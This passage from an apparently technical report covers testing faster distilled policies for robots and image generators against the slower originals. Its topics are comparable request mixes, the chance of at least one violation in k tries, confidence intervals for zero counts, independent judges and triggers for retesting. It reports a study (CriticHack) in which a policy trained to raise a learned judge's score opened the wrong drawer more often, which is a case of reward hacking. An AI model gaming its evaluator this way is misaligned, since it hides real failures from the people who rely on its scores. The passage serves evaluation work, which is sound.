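Giving both versions the same requests means they start with the same mix of request types. The mixes can still diverge if crashes remove more trials of one type, or if a time limit cuts off more of the slow version's long tasks. Logs from before and after an upgrade are even less comparable, because users may ask for different things. When the mixes differ, the deployer should compute a rate for each type of request and weight the rates by how often each type will come up in use.

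### At least one bad result in several tries

The average rate at which a policy breaks a restriction doesn't show how the failures are spread across requests. Suppose two policies each break a restriction in 2 percent of runs, but the first has a 2 percent chance of doing so on every request, while the second always does so on 2 percent of requests and never on the rest. If users repeat each request 50 times, the first policy breaks the restriction at least once on 64 percent of requests, and the second on only 2 percent.

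If $p_i$ is the chance of a bad result on request $i$, the share of requests with at least one bad result in $k$ samples is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$. A tester who draws $n$ samples for a request and finds $b$ bad ones can estimate this chance for any $k$ up to $n$ as

$$1 - \binom{n-b}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Ziv and Sharif used $k = 5$ for image generators, arguing that this better reflects a determined user, who can keep trying until an unsafe image appears. They also note that fast students may produce less varied images, which can move the average violation rate and the share of requests with at least one violation in $k$ tries in opposite directions. Suppose a slow policy has a 10 percent chance of breaking a restriction on each try at any request, while its student always breaks it on 15 percent of requests and never on the others. The average rises from 10 to 15 percent, but the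 share of requests with at least one violation in five tries falls from 41 to 15 percent.

A deployer needs both the average violation rate, which gives the expected number of incidents, and the share of requests with at least one violation in $k$ attempts. The share matters more if one violation would be serious. The deployer should use the same $k$ for both versions, and a sensible choice is the number of times that users will make the same request.

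A violation count of zero also needs a confidence interval. Abuelsamen recommends the Wilson formula because it still works at 0 and 100 percent. Under this formula, no violations in 20 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 16 percent. With no violations in 300 trials, the limit is 1.3 percent.

### An independent judge

The Walker's scoring model helps choose the movements that it later scores. If it overrates speed whenever the robot crouches, the controller will tend to pick crouched movements, and the model will then score them highly. Using the time saved by a faster sampler to generate extra candidates would give this error more chances to affect the choice.

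The simulator can provide independent measures of speed and torso height. Dong and colleagues recorded both when they changed the targets during a run, and they used the training data to convert each target from a 0-to-1 scale to a physical value. A tester could measure stride length from the positions of the feet, but only people can judge "humanness". The scoring model is also less reliable for some attributes than others. At best, it agreed with human comparisons of clips 92 percent of the time on speed and 82 percent on leg preference.

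A judge can look accurate overall and still miss the failures that matter for fidelity. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) studied Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against an instruction, on the task of opening the middle drawer of three. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance.

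When Luo and colleagues trained a policy to raise Robometer's score, its success rate rose by 10.2 points, but the share of trials in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. On a real robot, that share went from 8.3 to 24.2 percent. They noticed because they graded the simulated runs using the objects' positions and contacts, which Robometer doesn't receive. A deployer who has to use a learned judge should first check it on wrong-object failures. People who don't know which version they are watching should then grade a random sample of runs from both versions, in case the judge makes different errors on the fast version's movements.

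### When to test again

Ziv and Sharif note that companies routinely ship fast image generators as drop-in replacements for slower ones, although nobody had systematically checked whether the replacements keep the same safety properties. General rules on modified products may require a new check. For example, the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk AI system, which roughly means making a change that the first assessment didn't plan for and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The definition doesn't mention sampling steps or distillation, so whether a speedup counts depends on how it changes the system's behavior.

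A deployer can decide in advance which changes require the full test. These should include new student weights and any change to the number of steps, guidance scale or execution horizon. New hardware should also require the test, even if the network stays the same, because different timing changes how old each observation is when the robot acts on it.
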